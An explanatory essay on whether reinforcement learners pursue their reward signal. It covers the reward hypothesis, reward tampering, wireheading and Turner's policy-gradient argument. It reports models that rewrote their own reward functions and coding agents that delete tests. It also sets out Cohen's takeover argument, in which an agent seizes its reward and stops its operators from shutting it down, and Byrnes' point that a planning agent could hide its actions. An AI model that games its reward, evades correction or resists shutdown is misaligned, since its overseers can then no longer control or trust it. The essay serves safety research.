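# Outside Reward and Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning: What the Difference Implies for Machine Goals

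## How reinforcement learning works, and the argument about its goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn it the highest numerical score. The idea comes from research on animals, which found that an action that leads to something satisfying becomes more likely next time. Programs that learn this way have beaten the best human players at Go. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now also use the method to teach mathematics and coding to foundation models, the large models that first learn from vast amounts of internet data.

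Usually a designer writes the rule that produces the score, or people or other programs assign it. One argument concludes from this that a system that improves according to someone else's score has no goals of its own and does not even want the score. It holds that a system that generated its own motivation, as a curious child seems to, would be different. Whether the argument is right matters for predicting what advanced AI systems will pursue and for working out how people could get them to hold human values.

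### The loop of observation, action and reward

A robot that clears litter from an office building could learn by reinforcement as follows. At each step, its sensors deliver an observation, such as a paper cup two metres ahead and a battery at 60%. The robot takes an action, perhaps driving towards the cup. A counter in its onboard bin then sends a 1 if a piece of litter has just dropped in and a 0 if not. The learning program uses that number to adjust how the robot will act in future, and the loop starts again.

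The number is the *reward signal*. The rule that produces it, one point per piece of litter, is the *reward function*. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes, and training changes the policy so that the robot receives more reward.

Training aims to raise the *return*, the total of the rewards still to come. Most systems count later rewards for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

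Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot has time either to bin one cup at its feet, for a return of 1, or to drive for three steps to a corner where it can bin three cups in a row. With γ at 0.9, the corner is worth 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵, or about 1.98, so driving is the better choice. With γ at 0.5, the corner is worth about 0.22, so binning the nearby cup is better. The designer sets γ as well as the points, and so decides how much later rewards count.

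The robot cannot observe future rewards, so many methods give it a *value function*, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or action. A common method moves each estimate part of the way towards what the next step reveals:

new V(here) = V(here) + α × (reward + γ × V(next) − V(here))

V is the estimate and α (alpha) is the size of the adjustment. Start with every estimate at 0, α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9. On its first run the robot drives from the corridor into the canteen and bins a cup there, which ends the run. The canteen's value rises to 0.5. On the second run, the move into the canteen raises the corridor's value to 0.225, although the robot has never earned a point in the corridor. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, likens this to secondary reinforcement in animals, where a stimulus that repeatedly accompanies food becomes rewarding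 in itself. The detail matters for the argument about goals, because these estimates, and not the reward signal, select the robot's next move. (Other methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely when high reward has followed them.)

A robot that learns what to do directly from its rewards in this way is *model-free*. A *model-based* learner also learns to predict how the world will respond to its actions, and uses those predictions to plan. Suppose the canteen closes and people start eating lunch upstairs. The model-free robot keeps driving to the canteen until enough fruitless trips have lowered its estimates of the reward for going there. Once the model-based robot has observed people eating upstairs, it can predict that it will find cups there and plan a route before it has earned any points on that floor.

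Engineers draw the loop as two boxes, an agent and an environment, with the reward signal coming from the environment. Barto points out that the agent box stands only for the learning component, so an "external" reward can come from inside the robot or animal. The robot's own bin counter belongs in the environment box, and so do the brain circuits that produce reward signals in an animal. By convention, the environment includes whatever the learner cannot change at will, and the reward computation goes there because it defines the task. A learner could know exactly how the counter works and still be unable to change its rule.

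Barto also distinguishes rewards from reward signals. A reward is an object or event, such as food for an animal or the cup landing in the bin for the robot. The reward signal is the number that results. Someone who asks whether a machine "wants reward" could mean either one, and the answers may differ.

### Doing something for a reward and doing it for its own sake

Psychologists distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic motivation well before engineers borrowed the idea. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, Ryan and Deci (2000) define intrinsic motivation as doing an activity for its inherent satisfactions, and extrinsic motivation as doing it to attain a separable outcome. A student who does homework out of curiosity is intrinsically motivated, while one who does it to win a teacher's approval is extrinsically motivated.

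In the standard experiment, people do a task, and only some of them get a reward. The experimenter then says the task is over and leaves each person alone with it and a few distractions. The longer someone goes back to the task with no outside reason, the stronger their intrinsic motivation. Ryan and Deci cite a meta-analysis in which virtually every type of tangible reward undermined intrinsic motivation if people expected it and it depended on doing the task.

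People can endorse what they do for extrinsic reasons, though. Ryan and Deci compare a student who works only from fear of his parents' punishment with one who works because she believes the subject matters for her chosen career. Both work for a separable outcome, but the second student endorses what she is doing. Ryan and Deci call the process of taking in an outside value *internalization*. If people can make an outside standard their own, then the fact that a standard came from elsewhere does not by itself show that the goal isn't the learner's.

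Reinforcement learning makes a similar distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic reward. Extrinsic reward is for results outside the agent, such as a finished task or a person's approval. Intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own internal states, such as surprise or improvement in its predictions. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, a 2022 survey, adds that extrinsic reward, unlike intrinsic reward, comes from a fixed function that does not depend on the agent's past experience. The litter counter gives one point for the thousandth cup, as it did for the first, whereas a bonus for surprise would be large on the robot's first visit to a storeroom and close to zero on its twentieth.

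Barto stresses that the learning process can be the same in both cases. If a curiosity bonus replaces the litter counter, the value update given above stays the same, and only the source of the reward changes. This is a good reason to doubt that intrinsic reward requires a new kind of learner. It does not settle the argument about goals, since someone could reply that the source of the reward is what matters.

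### Why the question has practical weight

Two problems in AI safety depend on what a trained system is trying to achieve. The first is *reward hacking*, which *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines as earning high reward without completing the intended task. Dharna and colleagues imagine a home-cleaning robot that is rewarded for minimizing visible clutter, so it hides things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Reward hacking also happens in current training. When a coding model is rewarded for passing a set of hidden tests, known hacks include deleting tests and exiting early with a success status.

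The second is the *value-learning problem* of how to get a machine to learn and act on intended values that nobody can write down in full. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, argues that human values have too many dimensions for anyone to specify by hand, and that a machine could work out what people meant without being motivated to do it. Similarly, people know that sex evolved for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) also starts from the premise that artificial agents must be able to learn what humans value to be safe and ethical.

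A machine that wants its reward signal will always have a reason to hack it, while one that has come to want clean floors will not, though it may want the wrong version of clean floors. If a machine wants nothing, hacking is just unwanted behavior that training happened to strengthen.

### The argument and its two claims

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A function that the learner did not choose fixes what counts as success for a reinforcement learner.
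2. Reward changes the learner, but the learner does not want reward.
3. If the learner had a goal of its own, that goal would be either a standard of success it had chosen or the reward itself.
4. So a reinforcement learner has no goals of its own.
5. An agent that generates its own motivation chooses its own standard of success.
6. So an agent of that kind can have goals of its own.

Premise 1, the *supply claim*, is about where the standard of success comes from. Premise 2, the *motivation claim*, is about what goes on in the learner once the standard is in place. People often assert the two together, but they need different evidence. We can largely check the supply claim by reading the training code and finding out who wrote it. To check the motivation claim, we need to know what the trained system represents and what steers its choices.

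The supply claim is largely uncontested. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) states that AI research treats goals as reward maximization and that the engineer provides the reward function. It also describes theories that trace an animal's rewards to the need to keep its vital variables within viable bounds set by evolution. An animal doesn't choose its thirst, for example, so if the supply claim counts against machine goals, it seems to count against animal goals too. A defender of the argument therefore needs to identify some further difference between machines and animals.

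Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, firmly accepts the claim that a learner's goal is supplied from outside. She compares standard reinforcement learning to billiards, where the table limits how the balls can move but remains separate from them. A chess program cannot decide that the board now has nine squares a side. Likewise, the goal remains "something external or exogenous" to the learner, which acts to achieve it but cannot modify it. Roff adds, however, that more powerful learners may become able to reshape their rewards.

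Yet Roff rejects the motivation claim. She writes that the learner pursues whatever the reward is, and so she likens the learner to a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges each act by how much pleasure it will bring about. Gabriel (2020) takes up the comparison in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* and suggests that reinforcement learners will probably be easier to align with moral theories that maximize something than with theories built on rights. Roff's position is coherent, and it shows that "the goal comes from outside" and "the learner has no goal" are separate conclusions. Her evidence that the learner pursues reward is weaker, because she relies on the mathematics of the training problem, in which the agent maximizes reward by definition. That mathematics doesn't establish what any particular trained system does.

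In *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Ott (2019) argues that agents should assign their own rewards to stimuli and construct their goals internally, rather than have goals specified from outside. Ott takes the brain as a model. Nothing in human anatomy makes a ball crossing a line exciting, yet whole countries feel euphoria when it happens in a soccer match, and Ott concludes that people create such rewards within themselves. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the value of a stimulus is "predetermined and immutable by the agent", which Ott thinks leads to narrow systems and may make it harder for them to learn causes.

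Barto's point about the two boxes undercuts part of this. An animal's reward circuits are also in the environment box, so being inside the skull does not put them under the learner's control. Ott's second point still holds: in the brain, what an animal has learned affects how much dopamine (a chemical messenger central to reward) the same stimulus releases later, while the litter counter gives one point per cup whatever the robot has learned. This is a real difference in how flexible the reward is, but it takes more argument to get from flexibility to ownership.

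The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* is the best-known statement of the motivation claim. In its example, which is similar to the litter robot, reward for picking up trash strengthens the routines that recognize trash, seek it out and put it away. The essay predicts that the resulting agent will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake.

Animal research gives some reason to separate being changed by reward from wanting it. Barto describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. Experimenters then tested some of the rats on a full stomach. These rats ran more slowly at once, before they could learn that the food was now worth less to them. Both past reinforcement and present wanting affected their speed. The simple model-free robot has nothing that corresponds to hunger, so it is affected only by past reinforcement, and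 its behaviour stays the same until new rewards change its estimates.

Either claim could be true of the robot without the other. For example, the supply claim would be true and the motivation claim false if the designers wrote the reward function and the robot were model-based, had learned that points come from the counter, and picked whichever action it predicted would raise the count. If the bin had a test button that added points without any litter, this robot would keep pressing it.

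A robot could write its own scoring rule each morning, such as a point per cup in the canteen on Monday and a point per newspaper in the lobby on Tuesday, but still learn in the simple model-free way. Points would strengthen its habits, but no part of it would represent points or steer towards them, so it would drive past the test button. The motivation claim would be true of this robot, and the supply claim would be false. However, if the robot had bumped the button by accident during training, the extra points could have given it a habit of pressing. Behaviour alone may therefore not distinguish a robot that wants points from one that has only learned a habit of getting them.

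Premise 3 is the weakest step in the argument. A model-based robot might know what the button does, ignore it, and plan its way around locked doors to reach the last cup on the top floor. Litter in the bin looks very much like its goal. But the robot did not choose that standard, and litter in the bin is not the reward signal, so premise 3 rules it out. Anyone who accepts the motivation claim because training builds litter-seeking routines also has a reason to reject premise 3. The motivation claim may then leave the learner with a different goal from the one on the counter, rather than no goal.

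There are four views about a reinforcement learner's goals. The first is that its goal is its reward. The second is that reward shapes the learner without becoming its goal. The third is that intrinsically motivated agents have goals of their own. The fourth, a reply to the third, is that someone designs inner rewards too, so moving the source of reward inside the agent does not change who set the standard.

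| View | Is the supply claim true? | Is the motivation claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is the goal | Yes | No: the learner pursues reward |
| Reward only shapes the learner | Yes | Yes: the learner may want other things, or nothing |
| Intrinsic motivation gives the agent its own goals | Yes for learners on extrinsic reward, no for agents that generate their own goals | Open |
| Inner rewards are designed too | Yes for both kinds of agent | Open |

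## The view that a reinforcement learner's goal is its reward

Some of the founders of reinforcement learning accept that an engineer supplies the reward function but still hold that the learner pursues reward. The standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes a learner as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives" (quoted in Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Roff's version of this view rested on the definition of the training problem, but there are better arguments for the view.

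### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximizing the expected total of "a received scalar signal", meaning a single number at each step. If he is right, someone who wants the litter robot to keep the building clean, save its battery and avoid startling people can combine those three goals into one score.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what a goal must be like for this to hold. They define a history as a sequence of observations and actions, and treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories and between gambles over histories. They prove that a reward function can express these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Suppose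 a building manager is deciding what she wants from the robot.

1. *Completeness*: she can compare any two outcomes, even if only to call them equally good.
2. *Transitivity*: if she prefers a clean canteen to a clean lobby, and a clean lobby to a clean stairwell, she prefers the canteen to the stairwell.
3. *Independence*: if she prefers the canteen to the lobby, she also prefers a coin flip between canteen and stairwell to the same flip between lobby and stairwell, whatever the weight of the coin.
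4. *Continuity*: some gamble between the canteen and the stairwell is exactly as good to her as the lobby for certain.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies how much she prefers one to the other by a factor γ. The factor lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

The first four conditions guarantee that every history has a *utility*, a number such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average. One could then define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises utility. But that amount might depend on everything that happened earlier, so computing it could take a complete memory of the past. The fifth condition removes the problem, because it implies that

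u(step, then history) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(history)

Here u is utility and r is a reward that depends only on the step itself. Applying the formula repeatedly turns the utility of a whole day into a discounted sum of rewards, much like the return that training is meant to increase.

A simple goal can violate the fifth condition. Suppose the manager wants the robot to visit the canteen exactly once a day, so she prefers a route with one visit to a route with none. If both routes gain a visit at the start, the first has two visits and the second has one. Her preference then reverses, but discounting by a γ between 0 and 1 cannot reverse a preference. The designer can fix this by adding a count of the day's visits to the robot's observations, then rewarding the first visit and penalizing any others.

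Other limits are harder to engineer away. Abel and colleagues point out that completeness rules out the view that some values, such as happiness and justice, have no common measure. Independence rules out some reasonable attitudes to risk. Many people would take $1 million for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If an 89% chance of $1 million becomes an 89% chance of nothing in both options, the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people switch to the gamble on $5 million. The switch violates independence because both options changed in the same way. Abel and colleagues do not want to abandon reward, but they want researchers to know what they give up when they write a goal as a reward function.

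The direction of the proof matters more than these exceptions for the question of what machines want. Bowling and colleagues start with preferences and construct a reward function from them, so they don't show what a learner trained on a given reward function will prefer. The robot that ignores its test button and goes after litter can have preferences that satisfy all five conditions. A reward of one point per piece of litter then represents those preferences, and in that sense the robot maximizes reward without wanting the reward signal. A supporter of the motivation claim can therefore accept the whole theorem.

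Bowling and colleagues also extend their result to the usual engineering case, where a designer has the preferences and a separate agent learns. The extension fits the supply claim well, but it leaves open whether the learner ends up with the designer's preferences.

### Reward as a source of intelligence

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed a bolder hypothesis, that we can understand intelligence and its abilities as serving the maximization of reward. Sutton repeats it in his lecture slides. One of the paper's examples is a kitchen robot whose only reward is for cleanliness. To do really well, it would have to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, remember where they are, follow conversation well enough to predict the next mess, and encourage young children to make less mess. Nobody would need to set a separate target for each of these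 abilities.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, answers that the robot could also maximize cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the pets, the children and their parents. People would have to add constraints to prevent this, and check them again whenever the family got a new pet or had another baby. This is a good objection to the idea that one simple reward produces good behaviour, but not to the idea that the robot pursues its reward, since a robot that removed the family would still be pursuing cleanliness.

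In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) try to answer the worry about simple rewards. They object to the usual way of training language models, in which a person judges an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it will mark down any good idea they fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure what happens in the world, such as whether the person who ate the cake found it tasty.

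No single measurement covers everything people want, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that adapts to the user. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and output the reward as a single number. If the user asks for help getting fit, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and if the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. The system would then adjust the network according to how satisfied the user is. The agent would therefore optimize the measurements, while the system as a whole would optimize the user's feedback. Silver and Sutton argue that people could correct a bad reward function step by step, for instance when a machine that makes paperclips begins to cause concern, but they concede that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

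In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI alignment researcher Byrnes (2025) objects that an agent could game every proposed reward function. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on a Spanish exam, the agent can bribe or threaten the examiner. If it includes the user's feedback, the agent can force the user to give good feedback. Byrnes calls a system that chooses flexibly among a hundred such measurements "a 100-dimensional snake pit", since the agent could game each of them.

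Byrnes agrees that trial and error works today. When an agent misbehaves, developers switch it off, change the reward function and try again. He expects this to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, such an agent can prepare for its programmers to step in, perhaps by hiding what it is doing.

Sutton replied on X. Silver had separately argued on a DeepMind podcast that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change course before it paved the world with paperclips, though he did not claim to have the answers. That would work for a system that already had that goal, but Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write a reward function that produces such a system, and Silver did not offer one there.

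Byrnes's objection applies even if the agent does not want the reward signal itself. He stresses that a planning agent often judges its plans with its learned value function, which can diverge from the reward function in new situations. An agent that had come to want high step counts would be as interested in the paint shaker as one that wanted points.

### Reward tampering and wireheading

*Reward tampering* means interfering with the process that produces the reward, as when someone puts a step tracker on a paint shaker. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. The litter robot would tamper with the function if it rewrote its counter to give 100 points per cup. It would tamper with the input if it left the rule alone and repeatedly passed the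 same cup in front of its sensor. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, a 2026 paper on training networks to preserve care, also classifies falsified reports and hidden observations as input tampering.

The two kinds of tampering need different remedies. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, recommend *current-RF optimization*, in which the agent scores each plan with its current reward function (RF). The robot then has no reason to rewrite the counter, because doing so brings in no extra litter under the present rule. It still has a reason to dangle the cup, because the present rule gives a point whenever the sensor fires. To prevent this, the paper considers an objective that depends on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its sensor readings. The robot knows that it has only one cup, so it gains nothing by dangling it.

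The view that a learner's goal is its reward is ambiguous, as these designs show. The goal could be to receive a high number in future, which a robot could achieve by rewriting the counter. Or it could be to bring about whatever the present reward function favours, and rewriting the counter would not help with that. Both robots pursue a standard that an engineer supplied, but only the robot with the first goal pursues the signal for its own sake.

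Researchers call an agent's direct stimulation of its own reward *wireheading*. The idea goes back to James Olds and Peter Milner, who reported in 1954 that rats with electrodes in certain parts of the brain would repeatedly press a lever to give themselves a small electric current. In later experiments, some hungry rats kept pressing the lever and neglected food. In Barto's terms, the rats got the reward signal without the reward.

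The rats may not have wanted the signal all along. A rat has to feel the current before it starts to press for it, and a habit that grew stronger with every press could look much the same as wanting the signal. Human behaviour gives some evidence against the view that the reward signal is the goal. Byrnes notes that many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though they can predict the large reward signal it would produce.

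Language models have tampered with their rewards in at least one experiment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews work by Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained models on a series of tasks that became easier and easier to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. They did this less than 1% of the time in new environments, but neither retraining them not to game tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. The review cautions that such a series of tasks may not arise in ordinary training. The models may have been seeking reward, or they may have carried a habit of gaming tasks into a new setting, and distinguishing these explanations requires experiments designed to do so.

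### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable learner would work out for itself that tampering would get it more reward. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

The argument starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The number is always right, so what follows can't result from a badly chosen measure. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn which actions raise the number.

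Two hypotheses explain all the agent's past rewards equally well. The *distal* hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. They make different predictions only if something comes between the box and the camera, such as a sheet of paper with a 1 written on it.

An agent with a long future would gain from knowing which hypothesis is true, so it tests them by putting the paper in front of the camera. Its reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. From then on, its best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. People would object and switch it off, so the plan has to include stopping them. Raising the chance of full reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999% is still an improvement, so the agent would keep taking energy to make its reward more secure,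 including energy that people need for things like growing food.

Engineers could try to teach the agent that the paper doesn't count by holding it up themselves and pressing a button that means "ignore this reward". But the agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Cohen thinks enough steps like this might make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considers it, and he would like people to investigate this possibility.

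The argument needs six assumptions, and Cohen himself describes agents for which several of them fail.

| Assumption | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A system for one narrow task may never need to work out its goal |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and knows what information is worth | Cohen has deliberately designed an agent that breaks this assumption |
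| 3. It does not start out treating the distal hypothesis as far more likely | For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a story about computers on planet Earth |
| 4. Experiments are cheap | If the agent cares only about its next few rewards, an experiment uses up too much of the time it cares about |
| 5. Some available plan would give the agent lasting control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, and concerned only with rewards before the operator leaves, may have no such plan |
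| 6. A far more capable agent would beat the people trying to stop it, if winning is possible | Cohen thinks this one is pretty clear |

A host of the podcast Hear This Idea doubted that an agent could take over the world, since large groups of people have tried and failed. He also asked why an agent would bother when it could just edit the place in memory where its reward is stored. Cohen replied that people would notice and shut the agent down, so an agent that cared about future reward would also have to secure the computer.

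Another objection is that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people mostly care about other things, which challenges the step from "selected for reward" to "seeks reward". Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can test a trait only in real lives. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them, whereas a learning algorithm with a model of the world could imagine sperm banks and train for them in advance. This reply is fair for learners that practise on imagined cases where reward and the intended result differ, but it is weaker for a learner whose training never includes such a case. Some agents also stop receiving reward once their developers deploy them, so they could not learn from the paper test after that.

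Cohen disagrees most deeply with Alex Turner, whose *Reward is not the optimization target* denies that trained agents will generally want reward. Cohen finds it hard to believe that a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. It must learn what counts as success in each one, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It could then interfere with that observation.

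He also thinks the dispute is partly about words. He would say that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, while others would say that it just wants to win, and he takes these to mean the same thing. On his account, wanting only the intended result means having an enormous bias towards the distal hypothesis, so Turner is in effect denying assumption 3.

The translation is useful because it turns a dispute about wanting into a question about what training builds into a network. But it assumes that the agent treats the source of its reward as an open question that matters to its plans. A robot that only wants litter in the bin has no such reason to hold up the paper, since the result would not change what it does with the next cup.

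## The view that reward shapes a learner without being what it wants

Alex Turner did a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory and later recalled that he had still believed trained agents try to maximize their reward. In 2022 he argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this is generally false. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Suppose the sensor in the litter robot's bin breaks, so cups no longer earn points, but the test button still adds them. A reward optimizer would stay by the button, while a robot that wanted litter in the bin would keep collecting cups.

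Turner also claims that a reward does not measure how good an outcome is. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs might give it a biscuit when its front paws first leave the floor. The trainer sees no value in slightly raised paws, but the biscuit helps to build the skill. Turner would have designers ask what each reward will build in the learner instead of whether the reward function ranks outcomes correctly, which is the question the reward hypothesis encourages.

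In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without learning to predict the world. Developers use methods of this kind to train language models, so the essay's scope is still broad.

### How a policy-gradient method uses reward

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out a family of these methods called REINFORCE. The policy gives each action a probability, and the program picks an action at random according to those probabilities. Training changes the policy's *parameters*, the numbers that determine the probabilities, so as to raise the average reward:

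average reward = Σ P(a) × r(a)

The sum runs over the possible actions, P(a) is the probability of action a, and r(a) is its reward. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters. The *gradient*, which gives the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest, is therefore

gradient of average reward = Σ r(a) × gradient of P(a)

The program cannot compute this sum, because it observes a reward only for the action it took. But the gradient of log P(a) equals the gradient of P(a) divided by P(a), so we can rewrite the sum as

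gradient of average reward = Σ P(a) × r(a) × gradient of log P(a)

This is now an average over actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them. The program can take one action, multiply its reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and be right on average. That gives the update:

change in parameters = step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of log P(action taken)

The baseline is a reference level, such as the average of recent rewards. Subtracting it from the reward leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1, so Σ P(a) × gradient of log P(a) is zero. In practice, subtracting the baseline usually improves learning.

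Suppose the robot chooses between driving to the canteen (action A) and driving to the lobby (action B). Its parameters are two numbers called preferences, h(A) and h(B), and

P(A) = e^h(A) / (e^h(A) + e^h(B))

Both preferences start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The robot takes A and receives a reward of 1, with a step size of 1 and a baseline of 0. The gradient of log P(A) is 1 − P(A), or 0.5, for A's preference and −P(B), or −0.5, for B's. The preferences become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of A rises to 0.73. Other rewards for the same action would have had these effects:

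| Reward for A | New preferences for A and B | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.5 and −1.5 | 0.95 |

The reward scales the update and sets its direction, but it is never an input to the policy. The robot's policy receives only camera images and a battery reading. The preferences are not estimates of reward either, since adding 1,000 to both would not change the robot's behaviour. If someone removed the counter after training, the robot would drive to the canteen as often as before.

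Sam Ringer, in *Models Don't Get Reward*, compares reinforcement learning to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. This produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit. The comparison fits the basic policy update better than it fits systems that also train a value function, as many policy-gradient systems do. These systems use the value function's estimates as the baseline, so part of the system learns about reward, even if the policy that chooses the actions does not.

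Williams describes the system's objective as finding the parameters with the highest expected reward. This describes the search over parameters and does not specify what goals a network with those parameters would have, so it does not contradict Turner's view.

### From the update to the agent's motives

Turner argues that in a large network, the update builds whatever computations make the rewarded action more likely. His example is someone who goes out for pizza after work. Before the first bite, the person thinks that it will be fun to see friends, the shop is nearby, and the slice is close enough to bite. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which makes such thoughts more likely next time. If the person had also been thinking "this pizza will be so rewarding", the reward would have strengthened that thought too, but receiving a reward isn't enough to create thoughts about reward.

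Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He corrected this a few months later because an update can also create new computations, such as a rule against buying pizza when nearly full. His revised claim is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

Suppose a person rewards the litter robot by pressing a button, and the robot learns how the button works. Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests pleasure. With the new term, it is much less obvious why the robot would seize the button, since pressing it would mainly make the robot more inclined to press it again. A robot that wants litter in bins also has a reason to leave the button alone, because it would collect no litter while pressing it.

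An agent that doesn't want reward can still have a motive to take over the reward process. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that the robot might want control of the button to stop people from using it to change its goals.

Turner also considers why an early policy wouldn't learn to put litter away *because* this leads to reward. He answers by asking why a robot trained in a blue room wouldn't learn to put litter away because this leads to the wall being blue. Both thoughts would produce the rewarded action, and he sees no reason to single out the one about reward. The comparison is imperfect, because the wall is blue whatever the robot does, while reward depends on its actions. A robot that tracked reward could therefore learn something useful from it.

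### People as evidence

Turner's main real-world evidence is that people learn partly from their brains' reward signals, yet most do not try to stimulate those signals as strongly as they can. He argues that someone who has come to care about their dog can see that such stimulation, known as wireheading, would turn them into a person who neglects it. He allows that some people want reward very strongly and that many want it a little. He thinks that most people, unless they were really hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He similarly predicts that reward will be a secondary motive for capable AI.

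In an earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes distinguished weak and strong wireheading drives. An agent with a *weak* drive wants more reward, other things being equal, while an agent with a *strong* one cares about nothing else. He suggests that almost all people have at most the weak drive, though he doubts that pleasure and the brain's reward signal are quite the same.

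Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks people are weak evidence for this view. Commenting on *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that a lot goes on in human brains besides reinforcement learning, and that people's fear of death and hopes for their children do not look like products of an internal reward. If he is right, we can infer little from people's indifference to their reward signals about a machine that has only reward to learn from. Byrnes replies that a model-based learner's code can also contain a lot besides learning from reward, such as a world model that trains itself, and that he would still call the whole program a reinforcement learning agent. He conjectures that the brain works in very roughly this way. Philosophers also disagree about what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in people, a question de Font-Reaulx (2026)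 takes up in *Evidentialism about Reward*.

People might also pursue reward but predict it badly. Many say they would refuse to enter a machine that offered a lifetime of blissful simulated experience. They may refuse because they care about things other than experience, or because they vividly imagine their family's grief, feel terrible at the thought, and give that feeling more weight than decades of bliss.

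If brains are enough like reinforcement learners, the human case is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn from reward and still have other goals, but we can't infer much from it about how often this will happen in machines. In the same comments, Matthew Gray points out that some people do become heroin addicts, and he worries that avoiding heroin because others warn against it may not work for a superintelligence. Turner is more hopeful. He argues that if small differences between people decide who becomes an addict, designers who knew what they were doing might need only a small intervention to prevent the machine equivalent.

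### Agents that plan for reward

Turner accepts that some possible agents pursue reward. One is AIXI, which by definition chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, though no real computer could run it. He thinks AIXI would kill everyone and then wirehead forever, but he doubts that real training leads to anything like AIXI.

The model-based learners that engineers can build are harder to classify. Byrnes describes an agent that learns a model of the world and, from the rewards it experiences, a second model of how much reward to expect. It takes the actions that these models predict will lead to high reward. This agent is designed to plan for predicted reward, whereas a model-free learner may never plan at all. But it cannot test an imagined plan on the real reward function, so it has to rely on its own predictions, which assign value to things it knows about, such as cups and canteens.

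Byrnes pictures this system as an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits them. If the agent values something at 10 points and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the value of whatever the agent was thinking about. The demon follows simple rules and does not understand the world. Together they push towards maximum reward, but the agent itself pursues whatever it currently desires. Byrnes concludes that such a planning agent is usually trying to do something other than maximize its reward signal.

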